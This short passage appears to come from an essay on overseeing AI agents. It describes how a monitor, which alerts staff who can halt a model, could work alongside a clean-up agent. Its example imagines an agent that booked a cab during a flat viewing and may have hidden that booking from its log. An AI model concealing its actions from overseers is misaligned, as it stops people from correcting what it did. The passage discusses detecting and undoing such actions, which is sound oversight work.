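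A monitor and a clean-up agent would complement each other. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra inside the company alerts staff, who can halt the model's work and prevent further actions. In the flat viewing, the second agent would still have to deal with a calendar entry, a message in Kaida's inbox and a cab due at 13:30. If the first agent was merely confused, all three would be in its log, but if it had been trying to hide the cab, the second agent would have to check the cab company's records.
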